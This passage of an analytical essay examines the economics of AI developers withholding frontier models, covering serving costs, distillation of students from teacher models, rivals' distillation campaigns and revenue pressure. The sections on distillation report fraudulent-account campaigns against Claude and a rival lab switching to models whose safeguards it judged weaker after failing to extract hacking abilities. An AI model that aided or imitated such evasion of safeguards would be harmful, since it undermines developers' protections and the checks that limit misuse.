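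A release is hard to reverse because those businesses spend time adapting their software to the model and expect it to remain available. Selling access today therefore creates pressure to reserve chips for the model next year. A developer that expects to need those chips for a better model may prefer not to sell access at all. It can reduce the problem by announcing an end date at launch, but some customers will then decide that adapting to the model isn't worth the effort.

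Buyers also compare the new model with the next best one. Suppose an existing model does a job for $1 and fails 20% of the time, while the new one fails 10% of the time. If each failure costs the customer $20, the improvement is worth $2, so the customer will pay at most $3 for the new model. A developer that spends $10 to run the new model on that job can't recover its cost by raising the price.

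The limit on what customers will pay is probably the best explanation for withholding a model that is expensive but only slightly better. In this case, "too scarce to sell" means that the developer has the chips, but most customers don't value the improvement enough to pay for them. Some customers still might, because a failure that costs one company $20 may cost another $2,000. So the limit on prices rules out a mass-market release more easily than a small one.

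The last possible reason for withholding a model is that customers resent high prices and rationing. VentureBeat reported developers' anguish over GPT-4.5, but they were upset about losing the model, not about its price. Anthropic's quotas affected services that people already relied on. Releasing an expensive new model without changing existing plans takes nothing away from customers. They may complain that they can't afford it, but withholding it wouldn't make it more affordable.

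### Falling costs and an expensive frontier

The cost of serving a given level of ability also falls quickly. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the lowest cost of reaching particular scores on five benchmarks fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could match that score for 0.04 cents a question.

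Other studies have found slower declines. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) estimate a five- to tenfold annual decline for the models that offered the best performance for their price. They attribute about a threefold annual decline to better algorithms and most of the rest to better hardware and more competition. Zhu's quality-adjusted index falls by only about half each year, partly because it covers a much wider range of models, including many that were never the cheapest way to reach a given score.

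If a model costs k times what customers will pay, and costs fall by a factor of r each year, the wait until its abilities are affordable is

years of waiting = ln(k) ÷ ln(r)

| Yearly fall in cost | Wait if 3 times too expensive | Wait if 10 times too expensive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 13-fold (Roodman and Bye) | 5 months | 11 months |
| 5-fold (Gundlach and colleagues, low end) | 8 months | 17 months |
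| 2.1-fold (Zhu) | 18 months | 38 months |

Roodman and Bye also found that the cost of achieving a given score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, by 75-fold a year. At that rate, even a model that is ten times too expensive would become affordable in about six months. But they suggest that part of this early drop may come from the shrinking of a premium that developers can charge until competitors catch up, which doesn't make the model cheaper to run.

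On the 13-fold estimate, the 30% rise in chip prices in 2026 cancelled out only about five weeks of falling costs. Clark summarises an argument by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that computing power could become ten times as expensive once AI can do what top human workers do, because buyers who want it for that work would outbid those with less valuable uses. A tenfold increase would cancel out almost a year of falling costs.

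Customers may never get the original large model, even when its abilities become cheap. Much of the saving comes from new models that reach the same score with less computing power, including smaller models trained from larger ones. OpenAI offered GPT-4.5's API customers GPT-4.1 rather than a cheaper GPT-4.5. A developer can therefore withhold a particular model permanently, even if customers get something as good within months.

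The newest model stays expensive because developers use their efficiency gains to build larger models that reason for longer. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running frontier models on benchmarks rose three- to 18-fold a year, even as the price of achieving any given score fell. If a developer trained a new model every six months, and each was initially ten times too expensive to sell and took 11 months to become affordable, the developer would always have one or two such models waiting.

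## Large models as teachers for cheaper products

A developer can profit from a model that is too expensive to sell by distilling it, which means using it as a teacher to train a cheaper student model. The student has fewer parameters, or uses fewer of them for each token, so it takes fewer chips to serve. A student trained only on ordinary text would usually be much weaker than the teacher. The teacher narrows the gap by providing better training material.

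### Copying the teacher's probabilities

In ordinary pretraining, a model learns from the word that actually came next in a text. Given "She poured the coffee into a", the model assigns a probability to every possible next word. If the next word in the text is "cup", training raises the probability of "cup" and lowers all the others, including that of "mug", which would have been just as sensible.

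A teacher can give the student a fuller answer. It reads the same text, and the student learns to match its probabilities for all the possible words, which researchers call soft targets. The loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, is

soft loss = −Σ p(w) × ln q(w)

where p(w) is the teacher's probability for the word w, q(w) is the student's, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The loss is lowest when the two sets of probabilities are identical. A developer can also mix in the ordinary loss, which uses only the actual next word (the hard target):

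total loss = λ × soft loss + (1 − λ) × (−ln q(actual word))

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1. With a vocabulary of only three words, one training step might look like this:

| Next word | Teacher | Student | Push from soft targets | Push from the word "cup" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| cup | 0.6 | 0.5 | +0.1 | +0.5 |
| mug | 0.3 | 0.2 | +0.1 | −0.2 |
| glass | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.2 | −0.3 |

The pushes measure how strongly each kind of target moves the student's internal score for a word. The soft loss is 1.02, and it would fall to 0.90 if the student matched the teacher exactly. The ordinary loss is 0.69, so with λ at 0.5 the total loss is 0.86.

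Training on the soft targets raises the probability the student assigns to "mug", while training on the text alone lowers it. Ordinary training would eventually correct this if the same sentence appeared many times, sometimes ending in "mug". But most long passages occur only once, so one example with the teacher's soft targets can provide information that would otherwise take many examples.

To produce soft targets, the teacher only has to process existing text, which takes much less compute than generating new text. Storage is more of a problem, because with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and two bytes per probability, the soft targets for a trillion tokens of text would fill 200 petabytes. A developer can keep only the probabilities of the few most likely tokens at each position, or run the teacher during the student's training and store nothing.

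### Using the teacher's answers and grades

The teacher can also write the student's training text. *Scaling Laws* (Patel, Nishball and colleagues, 2024), an article for the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes how developers do this for code. A model writes programming questions and several solutions to each. The developer runs the solutions, keeps the ones that pass their tests, and trains the student on those. This method, called rejection sampling, discards many of the tokens that the developer has paid to generate.

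The student trains on answers that are better than the teacher's average, because the tests have removed many of the mistakes. The developer can also produce text that is scarce on the internet. Meta, for example, had a model translate Python programs into PHP, a language with less public code.

When training examples can't be tested automatically, the teacher model can judge them. Meta used an earlier version of Llama 3 to pass or fail code that could not be run, such as pseudocode, based on its correctness and style. Models can also help select which examples are worth training on. When Meta was preparing Llama 4 Maverick, released in 2025, it had Llama models tag easy examples and removed more than half of the data for one training stage.

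In reinforcement learning, the student writes its own answers and the teacher scores them. The teacher may read thousands of tokens but needs to write only a few, so even a very slow and expensive model can serve as the teacher. Patel and colleagues argue that a better judge produces a better dataset, which gives a developer a reason to use its strongest model.

### When distillation pays

Suppose the teacher costs $20 to run per million tokens and the student costs $3. The developer has the teacher write one trillion tokens of training data, for $20 million, and spends another $30 million on training the student. Every million tokens that customers get from the student instead of the teacher then saves $17:

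break-even demand = ($20 million + $30 million) ÷ $17 per million tokens ≈ 2.9 trillion tokens

A service that sells 100 billion tokens a day would reach this total in a month, but one that sells a billion a day would need eight years, and both models would be obsolete long before then. Distillation therefore suits mass-market products. A developer with a few high-paying customers may do better to let them use the teacher.

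The result depends on several assumptions:

| Change to the example | Up-front cost | Saving per million tokens | Break-even demand |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No change | $50 million | $17 | 2.9 trillion |
| Teacher runs at half the cost, on chips idle at night | $40 million | $17 | 2.4 trillion |
| Student needs twice as many tokens for the same job | $50 million | $14 | 3.6 trillion |
| Developer keeps a quarter of what the teacher writes | $110 million | $17 | 6.5 trillion |
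| Developer trains the teacher for $500 million, only for this | $550 million | $17 | 32 trillion |

(Demand here means the number of tokens the teacher would have needed to do the same work.)

The last row matters most for withheld models. A developer that has already trained a large model for its own research can ignore the training cost when deciding whether to distil it. If it trains a large model solely as a teacher, revenue from the student models has to cover the full training cost.

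The calculation also assumes that only a distilled student could replace the teacher. If the developer could train an equally good small model on ordinary data for the same $30 million, the $20 million spent on the teacher's tokens would be wasted. A teacher's value depends on how much better the student is than a small model trained without it, and developers rarely publish that comparison.

### Llama 4 Behemoth

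Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (April 2025) announced two models that anyone could download, Scout and Maverick, and previewed a third, Behemoth, which had taught them. Behemoth had nearly two trillion parameters and used 288 billion of them for each token. Maverick had 400 billion and used 17 billion, so it needed about a fifth of Behemoth's memory for its weights and about a seventeenth of the calculation per token.

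Meta trained Maverick on a mixture of soft and hard targets and changed the balance between them as training went on. To save computation, it reused the probabilities Behemoth produced during its own training, and ran Behemoth separately only on text that was new to Maverick's training. Meta credited this method, codistillation, with substantial improvements in quality, but did not give scores for a Maverick trained without Behemoth.

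Meta released Behemoth's student models while Behemoth itself was still in training, which was the reason it gave for not yet releasing Behemoth. It presented the model as a future member of the Llama 4 family. Press reports in May 2025 said that Meta had postponed the release because engineers were struggling to improve the model enough, and Meta had not released it by the end of the year. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), a set of technical notes that shares its title with Meta's post, bases its description of Behemoth on the original announcement.

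Behemoth is good evidence that an unreleased model, even an unfinished one, can help produce products. But if the press reports were right, Meta would have released Behemoth had it turned out better, so the case gives little support to the idea that firms withhold good models because teaching other models is more profitable than selling them.

### The dispute over Claude 3.5 Opus

Claude 3.5 Opus would be a purer example of a model kept back because its student made better business sense, if a December 2024 article by Patel and colleagues is right. They claimed that Anthropic had finished training the model and that it performed well, but that the company used it to generate data and score answers for a new version of the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They said Sonnet improved a great deal while costing about the same to run, so there was little reason to sell the more expensive Opus. The newsletter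 Understanding AI repeated the claim the following week.

In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Amodei denied that training Claude 3.5 Sonnet had "in any way" involved a larger or more expensive model. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO addresses Claude Sonnet rumors and puts Deepseek progress in perspective* interpreted this as a rejection of the Opus rumor.

Both accounts could be true if Amodei meant only the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024. Patel and colleagues were writing about the upgraded version released that October, while Amodei dated Sonnet's training to nine to twelve months before his essay, which fits only the June model. But he explicitly mentioned the rumours, and a reader would naturally take "in any way" to cover the version then on sale.

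Amodei was in a position to know, and his denial was specific and on the record. It also suited his essay's argument, which compared Sonnet's training cost, a few tens of millions of dollars, with a Chinese competitor's. That figure would have been misleading if Sonnet had depended on a much more expensive teacher. But Patel and colleagues gave no source for their claim, so the denial deserves more weight, and the Opus story should not count as an established case of a firm withholding a teacher.

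Amodei did not deny that a Claude 3.5 Opus existed. The essay says AI companies sometimes train larger models that are not yet ready or take more than one attempt to get right. If Opus was disappointing, that would explain why it was not on the market, even if it was never used for distillation.

### Cheap models in 2026

Anthropic used Model 2 to generate data, which is close to teaching, but the data could be for a cheaper product, the next large model or safety tests. Its use therefore doesn't show that Model 2 helped train anything on sale. Axios reported that staff also used Mythos 5 heavily to generate data while vetted users could buy it, so a model evidently doesn't have to be off the market to be a useful source of data.

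OpenAI's recent models show how good a cheap product can become. The company sells a large model called Astra and a cheaper one called Sol. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put GPT-6.2 Sol level with GPT-6 Astra on its combined index of AI tests, at about 15% of the cost per task. GPT-6.2 Sol kept the prices listed in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol*, with a basic price per token that was a fifth of GPT-6 Astra's. The rest of the difference presumably comes from Sol using fewer tokens and from a larger discount on text the model has already processed.

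Scores and prices aren't enough to establish that Astra taught Sol. Better training data, a more efficient design or longer reinforcement learning could have had the same effect. The 15% figure is also based on what customers pay, so it may partly reflect a thinner profit margin.

How well the cheaper model performs also depends on the task. GPT-6.2 Sol scored three points lower than its predecessor on Artificial Analysis' index of coding agents, mainly because it left key facts out of its answers to questions about code. On another coding test, FrontierCode 2.0, it came within half a point of the newer GPT-6.2 Astra at about a fifth of the cost, according to OpenAI figures in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026). A customer would need to try both models on its own work to know whether the cheaper one was good enough.

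### Why not sell the teacher too?

A PhD student who did not work at an AI company told Field and colleagues that companies would sell only distilled versions of their base models. The student reasoned that the base model would be uneconomical to serve and that selling it would risk letting others distill it.

The economic reason is stronger when chips are scarce. Suppose the student from the break-even example sells for $10 per million tokens and the teacher for $50. The teacher makes $30 in profit per million tokens and the student makes $7, but each dollar spent on chips brings in $3.33 from the student and only $2.50 from the teacher. A developer that can't get more chips should therefore serve the student's customers first. The teacher would have to sell for about $67 to bring in as much per dollar spent on chips. If the developer has spare chips or can rent more, selling the teacher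 at $50 is still profitable.

A good distilled model also takes most of the market for the large model that trained it. Suppose the large model would earn $3 billion if it were the only one on sale, and a distilled version satisfies nine-tenths of that demand. Selling the large model as well might then add only $300 million. If releasing it would cost $500 million in safeguards and lost research time, the developer should sell only the distilled version, even though releasing the large model would have been worthwhile if no distilled version existed.

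When a distilled student model succeeds, the developer gains less from releasing its teacher. But the developer could still use the teacher for distillation and other internal work after releasing it, so withholding it makes sense only if some other drawback of release outweighs the remaining gain. An obvious candidate is the risk that competitors will copy the teacher.

OpenAI has repeatedly decided that the larger model's remaining advantage is worth offering to customers. GPT-6 Astra had not yet launched in mid-August, yet on September 29, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol after just 7 days* (2026) found that the new Sol scored one point below it on the overall index, at $0.72 per task instead of $3.26. OpenAI kept selling Astra to customers who wanted the extra point or whose work involved tasks with a wider gap between the models. In November it launched a new Astra,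 five points better than the old one, alongside the new Sol.

That launch also gave OpenAI a good opportunity to withhold the larger model, GPT-6.2 Astra. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI judged Astra to have reached its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement and Sol not to have. By selling only Sol, OpenAI could have met most customers' needs while denying competitors the model that was better at AI research. Instead, it released both and strengthened its protections against unauthorised distillation.

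## Keeping a model's outputs and abilities from rivals

Releasing a model can help a developer's rivals. They can distil it, which means training their own models on its outputs, or use it as a tool in their research. They also learn what is possible, which may be all they need to attempt the same thing.

Rivals can train on a model's answers, use the model in their research, or learn from an announcement what can be built, and a developer needs a different precaution against each. It can make the answers less useful for training and still sell them. To stop rivals from using the model in their research, it has to refuse them as customers or block that kind of work. Only secrecy prevents rivals from learning from an announcement, because they don't need access to the model to do so. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview off general sale but announced its hacking abilities, so other developers learned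 that such a model could be built.

Field and colleagues heard in 12 of their 25 interviews with AI researchers that companies would keep research-capable models internal to avoid speeding up competitors. The spread of capabilities to outsiders, which includes distillation, came up in six. Public debate has mostly been about distillation, perhaps because it leaves evidence in the developer's own records.

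### What Anthropic and OpenAI have reported

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of "industrial-scale" distillation. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, each a request and the model's answer. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the accounts broke its regional restrictions as well as its terms of service.

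The requests concentrated on coding, tool use and multi-step reasoning. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers for use in reinforcement learning. Anthropic caught MiniMax while MiniMax was still training the model it wanted the data for. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its requests to it within 24 hours.

By September the list had grown to seven Chinese developers, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). The counts are minimums:

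| Developer | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alibaba | Not named | 151 million (May to July) |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million (May to July) |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million (14 days in July) |
| Zhipu, also called Z.ai | Not named | 3.4 million (17 days in June and July) |
| Xiaomi | Not named | 400,000 (20 days in March and April) |
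| MiniMax | 13 million | No count |
| SenseTime | Not named | No count |

The September counts total about 190 million exchanges, though better detection may explain some of the increase. Not every exchange produced new training data. Zhipu, for example, used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected. Anthropic also said that Moonshot and DeepSeek had passed some of their own customers' questions to Claude and presented the answers as their own models' work.

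Some of these companies also used Claude as a research tool. Alibaba used it to develop training environments and study new model designs, while SenseTime used it to launch and monitor training runs. Preventing distillation alone would not stop rivals from using a developer's model for this work.

OpenAI made a similar accusation in February, when it told a US House committee that DeepSeek was making "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American models, as Seetharaman and Arámburo (2026) reported in *OpenAI says China's DeepSeek trained its AI by distilling US models*. OpenAI had been raising the issue privately since shortly after DeepSeek released its R1 model, according to a Bloomberg report carried by the Taipei Times (2026).

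On September 30, OpenAI said it had stopped another campaign in July. *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users over two days, and that the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by the time it ended the campaign. OpenAI attributed a core part of the activity to people working for Moonshot but published no technical evidence. Anthropic has described in general terms how it identified the companies and says it is highly confident, but outsiders can't check its records either.

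### How the accused have responded

US officials accused Moonshot in July of distilling Claude Fable 5 to make its Kimi K3 model. In *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, Shen (2026) reports that a Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, replied that Fable had gone public on July 1 and K3 on July 15, and joked that the company must have trained a frontier model in 15 days. Fable 5 first went on general release on June 9, five weeks before K3, but even five weeks is very little time to train a large model from scratch. However, a developer can add a rival's answers late in training, and it can collect them from earlier models, as Anthropic says Moonshot did. Xian's reply is a good answer to the claim that K3 is essentially a copy of Fable 5, but not to the broader charge of distillation.

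Alibaba did not respond when the Chinese state newspaper Global Times asked about Anthropic's accusation in June (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). In September, China's Ministry of Commerce called the American allegations groundless and described distillation as a common and neutral technique that US companies also use (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

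Anthropic's complaint met scepticism in the West too. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, notes that Anthropic had recently agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors who accused it of downloading their books from pirate libraries. Anthropic had not announced any lawsuits against the three companies. Experts cited by Shen said copyright does not protect a model's outputs. If they are right, Anthropic has a weaker legal case but, by Arrow's reasoning about unprotected knowledge, a stronger commercial reason to withhold its models.

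### How much ability distillation transfers

*Keeping up with the GPTs* (Epoch AI, 2026) compares DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, with models DeepSeek distilled from it. AIME and MATH test competition mathematics, and GPQA Diamond tests PhD-level science.

| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1 (the teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
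| Largest student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Medium student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Small student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Smallest student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The small student nearly matches the teacher on MATH but scores about 30% lower on the other two tests. Judged by MATH alone, distillation appears to save a developer almost all of the computing power it would otherwise need, but on GPQA Diamond it reduces that need only several-fold. Epoch AI guesses that the GPQA Diamond figure is also about right for broad ability, though it calls the evidence patchy.

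The accused companies had more than enough data. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, cites an estimate by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert that Anthropic's 16 million exchanges contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. Epoch AI found that about 4 billion tokens can be enough to distil R1.

These companies' continued use of distillation shows that it helps, but not that it helps a lot. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) argues that they would be making a remarkable strategic error if distillation weren't worthwhile. But even at Fable 5's price of $50 per million output tokens, Lambert's estimate comes to between $7.5 million and $20 million, and a company might well spend that on a modest improvement to a model that costs far more to train.

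To test properly how much the distilled data helped, someone would have to train the same model with and without it, and nobody outside the accused companies has the materials to do that. CNAS notes that Chinese models come closer to American ones on coding tests than on abstract puzzles. This could be because coding skill is easier to extract, or because Chinese developers concentrate on skills that customers will pay for.

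Anthropic says that Chinese developers' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on what they extract from American models. Anthropic wants tighter controls on chip exports and presents distillation as a way around them, so it has an interest in this view. Epoch AI thinks computing power matters most. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, a gap that distillation wouldn't close even if it cut the computing power they need several-fold. The two positions are compatible, because distillation could help followers significantly while most of their progress still comes from their own chips, their own experiments and ideas they pick up elsewhere.

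A follower also has to run its own reinforcement learning to build a reasoning model. A rival's model can grade the answers the follower's model gives, as Claude did for DeepSeek, but the follower still needs chips and practice tasks.

### Protecting a model while selling it

The simplest measure is a contract term that forbids customers from building competing models. It doesn't burden most customers, but it is hard to enforce against a company that hides its identity or operates in another country. It can also deter honest customers whose own AI products might count as competition.

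Anthropic weakened Fable 5's answers for users it detected doing research on language models. It did this secretly at first and began to disclose it after a backlash, but it still withholds the model's latest abilities from this kind of work, according to *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays*, a commentary from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The commentary compares this to Google forbidding people to use its search engine for work on a competing one. The restriction also affects academics and small startups that are no threat to Anthropic. But it shows that a firm worried about helping rivals' research can sell a limited version of a model instead of keeping the model internal.

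Developers can also hide a model's reasoning. The reasoning is especially useful for training a student model because it shows how to reach the final answer. OpenAI keeps it from customers, and its *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* explains that extracting it can help others reproduce a model's capabilities. Claude provides a summary instead of the full text. Hiding the reasoning makes it harder for honest customers to find out why an answer went wrong, and they usually pay for the reasoning they can't read. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic also stopped new API accounts from editing earlier parts of some conversations, though software developers may have innocent reasons to do so, such as saving tokens.

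Identity checks take customers' time and require them to give up some privacy. Anthropic can require these checks for accounts that show signs of abuse, and bans accounts that fail. It has also tightened verification for students, security researchers and startups, because people were setting up fraudulent accounts through the programmes meant for these groups.

Automatic blocking will cut off some honest customers. Suppose a developer has 10 million honest accounts and 24,000 fraudulent ones, and its classifier catches 90% of the fraudulent accounts but wrongly flags one in a thousand honest ones. It would flag 21,600 fraudulent accounts and 10,000 honest ones, so nearly a third of the flagged accounts would be honest. The developer could review each case before banning anyone, but this would take staff time and give the fraudulent accounts longer to operate.

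Developers may also be unable to see distillation on cloud platforms that resell their models. CNAS notes that Amazon's AWS, for example, promises not to share customers' inputs and outputs with model developers. Businesses that chose AWS for its confidentiality would object if it ended that promise.

These measures can work. Zhipu tried to extract Fable's hacking abilities before it released its GLM-5.3 model, but gave up because Anthropic's safeguards made the results worse. It then turned to the leading model of another American developer, and to Anthropic's own older Claude Opus 4.6, because it judged their safeguards weaker. Anthropic had protected Fable, but Zhipu could still get help from a model that Anthropic did not control.

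### How much time withholding could buy

Withholding a model is a more reliable defence against distillation than any filter. *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are locking up their latest models* (The Economist, April 2026) argued that limiting a model's release makes it harder to steal. Anthropic's experience so far supports this, as by September it had seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5. But rivals could try to learn many of the same skills from Fable 5, the version on general sale.

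The value of this protection depends on how quickly rivals would catch up anyway. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by about four months, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The gap averaged eight points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. It had widened slightly since October 2025. Abramovitch assumed a longer lag of 6 to 12 months. The practical gap may be longer than four months, because distilled models often do better on benchmarks than on other work.

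Suppose distillation gives followers a threefold saving in computing power, and their chips and methods together improve tenfold a year. If every leading developer stopped selling its best models, followers would need extra time to make up for the lost saving:

extra time = ln(3) ÷ ln(10) ≈ 0.48 years, or nearly six months

The lag would grow from four months to about ten, or to between seven and eight with a twofold saving. Both assumed rates are rough, and the calculation leaves out the help followers get from using the models as research tools.

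A single developer that withholds a model gains much less time than this, because rivals can learn from the next best model on sale. Model 2 was only about a month ahead of Mythos 5 on Anthropic's index, and anyone could buy Fable 5. Keeping Model 2 internal therefore probably delayed would-be distillers by about a month at most in general ability. Not having it as a research assistant may have held them back more, since Model 2's advantage was much larger on Anthropic's own engineering problems. If Anthropic withheld the model because of competitors, its reason was more likely to deny them that assistant than to stop them from copying the model's answers.

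Hacking ability provides a rough check on these numbers. By the end of September, Anthropic was warning that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 rivalled Claude Mythos at hacking, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*. That was less than six months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and Anthropic had never put the model's full hacking abilities on general sale. If followers usually take four months to match a released model, withholding this ability delayed them by at most about two more months. Followers may be faster or slower at matching other skills. Other American developers were also selling models good at hacking, so the case shows how little one company can achieve alone and doesn't test what they could all achieve together.

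Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* argues that American developers lose tens of billions of dollars building models that open competitors distil and turn into cheap commodities after release. Delaying a release postpones that competition, but it has limited value to a seller, because a developer can't charge a premium for a model it isn't selling. If a three-month delay also makes rivals catch up three months later, the developer can charge a premium for just as long, only later. It gains from the delay if a distilled competitor would have undercut its older products, or if it can use the model profitably in the meantime, for instance to increase its research lead.

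The four-month figure applies to open models. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are much closer to one another in ability, and each has a strong model of its own to distill from, so they have less to gain than a follower does from distilling one another's models. They could still benefit from using those models in research or from learning what the models can do.

### Leaks, parallel discovery and the interests of incumbents

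Employees can take ideas to a competitor even if the model stays internal, as Renaissance found when two researchers left for Millennium. Epoch AI lists staff moves and gossip among the ways methods spread from companies with a lot of computing power to those with less. The leading developers also learn from their followers, especially those that publish their models.

Researchers can also rediscover a method once they know it works. Epoch AI calls this the "four minute mile" effect, after the running barrier that others broke soon after the first runner did. A small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release and with little public information. Several developers released their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first, o1, even though OpenAI hid o1's reasoning. One of these, DeepSeek's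 R1, may have needed only a tenth of o1's training compute, although the figure for o1 is speculative.

These examples do not show how fast rivals would have moved if OpenAI had kept o1 secret. They might have taken longer to try the same approach, or might already have been working on it. To keep rivals from catching up this way, a developer has to give up publicity as well as sales, which is hard for a company that needs to impress investors.

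Critics also suspect that warnings about copying serve the companies that issue them. OpenAI and Anthropic have both urged US policymakers to take the risks of powerful open-weight models seriously, and both would benefit from restrictions on those models. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reports that David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, is among those who say this could amount to regulatory capture. Advocates of open models fear that treating distillation as theft would also restrict models that people developed independently, so researchers would lose models they can study and modify freely. OpenAI's spokesperson told Axios that progress in Chinese open models is not an argument against openness.

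A developer with an interest in warning about copying may still be a real victim of it, even if it exaggerates how much the copying matters. But withholding a model also hurts rivals that aren't copying anything. The Economist points out that independent applications such as Cursor can't build on a model they can't access. Some of their customers may then switch to the developer's own tools, such as Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex. A developer might therefore restrict a model to prevent distillation, to keep customers away from independent software companies, or both, and outsiders can't tell from the restriction alone which motive mattered more.

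## Revenue, investors and market share as reasons to release

A developer that keeps a model away from competitors also gives up the customers who would have paid for it. The accounts Anthropic had to publish before its November 2026 stock market listing allow a rough estimate of what that costs.

### What Anthropic earns and owes

Anthropic's revenue was $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, twelve times its revenue a year earlier (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Revenue grew 47% over the previous quarter, down from 144% the quarter before (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). The dollar increase also fell, from $6.8 billion to $5.4 billion.

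Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million in the second quarter. It mainly blamed $5.0 billion of computing on short-term contracts, which costs much more than computing booked years ahead, and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Without the donation charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion, so the loss doesn't mean it has to sell every model immediately to survive.

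Anthropic's future bills put more pressure on it. It has committed to spend about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. About $70 billion of that falls due within 12 months, according to AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). Four quarters of revenue at the third quarter's level would bring in $68 billion, so revenue has to keep growing. Anthropic can still survive a bad quarter, because it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, enough for about two years of payments at $70 billion a year.

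A bill that a firm owes however it uses its chips limits how long it can wait for a profit, even though the bill doesn't change which use is most profitable. Serving customers brings in money this month, while research may take a year to produce something they will pay for.

### What a six-week delay costs

Third-quarter revenue works out at about $185 million a day. If a tenth of it depended on a new model, delaying that model's release by six weeks would cost

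$185 million × 42 days × 0.10 ≈ $780 million

| Length of delay | 5% of revenue depends on the model | 10% | 25% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 weeks | $130 million | $260 million | $650 million |
| 6 weeks | $390 million | $780 million | $1.9 billion |
| 15 weeks | $970 million | $1.9 billion | $4.9 billion |

The share of revenue at risk from a delay is the most uncertain number here. Most customers who use an older Claude model would keep paying for it during the delay. The revenue at risk comes from new customers, extra use by existing ones, and customers who would switch to a competitor without the new model.

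The firm also loses less profit than revenue, because it doesn't have to run the model for those customers. At a 50% margin, the six-week delay costs $390 million in profit, or less if researchers make good use of the spare chips. Anthropic could easily afford that, since it is under 0.3% of the money it has available. But losing $780 million of revenue in the third quarter would have cut its growth from 47% to 40%, which investors would have noticed.

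The calculation assumes that sales recover fully when the model comes out. If a fifth of the missing sales go to a competitor and stay there, Anthropic loses another $3.7 million a day, or about $1.35 billion over the following year, which is more than the immediate loss. The loss is smaller if some customers postpone their projects until the model arrives.

In 2025, Field and colleagues interviewed a startup founder who thought people overrate the chance that companies will keep their models secret, because "holding a model back is expensive". The founder was thinking more about fundraising than lost sales, since developers "need to raise another $20 billion every year" and have to show investors growing revenue to do so. Financial pressure came up in ten of the 25 interviews. The argument is weaker for Anthropic than it was in 2025 because the company has more cash, although its bills have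 grown too.

### How quickly a lead loses its value

Customers pay extra for the best model only until a competitor offers something as good. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), an analyst's note, gives leads on benchmarks a half-life of six to 12 months. If the extra amount customers will pay also halves every h months, whether or not the model is on sale, a delay of d months costs this share of everything the firm could have earned from its lead:

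share lost = 1 − 2^(−d/h)

A six-week delay loses 8% of a model's commercial value if that value halves every 12 months, and 15% if it halves every six. The value may halve faster than that, since Amodei has written that leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. If it halves every three months, a six-week delay loses 27% and a fifteen-week delay loses more than half. These losses are smaller if rivals catch up mainly by distilling the model.

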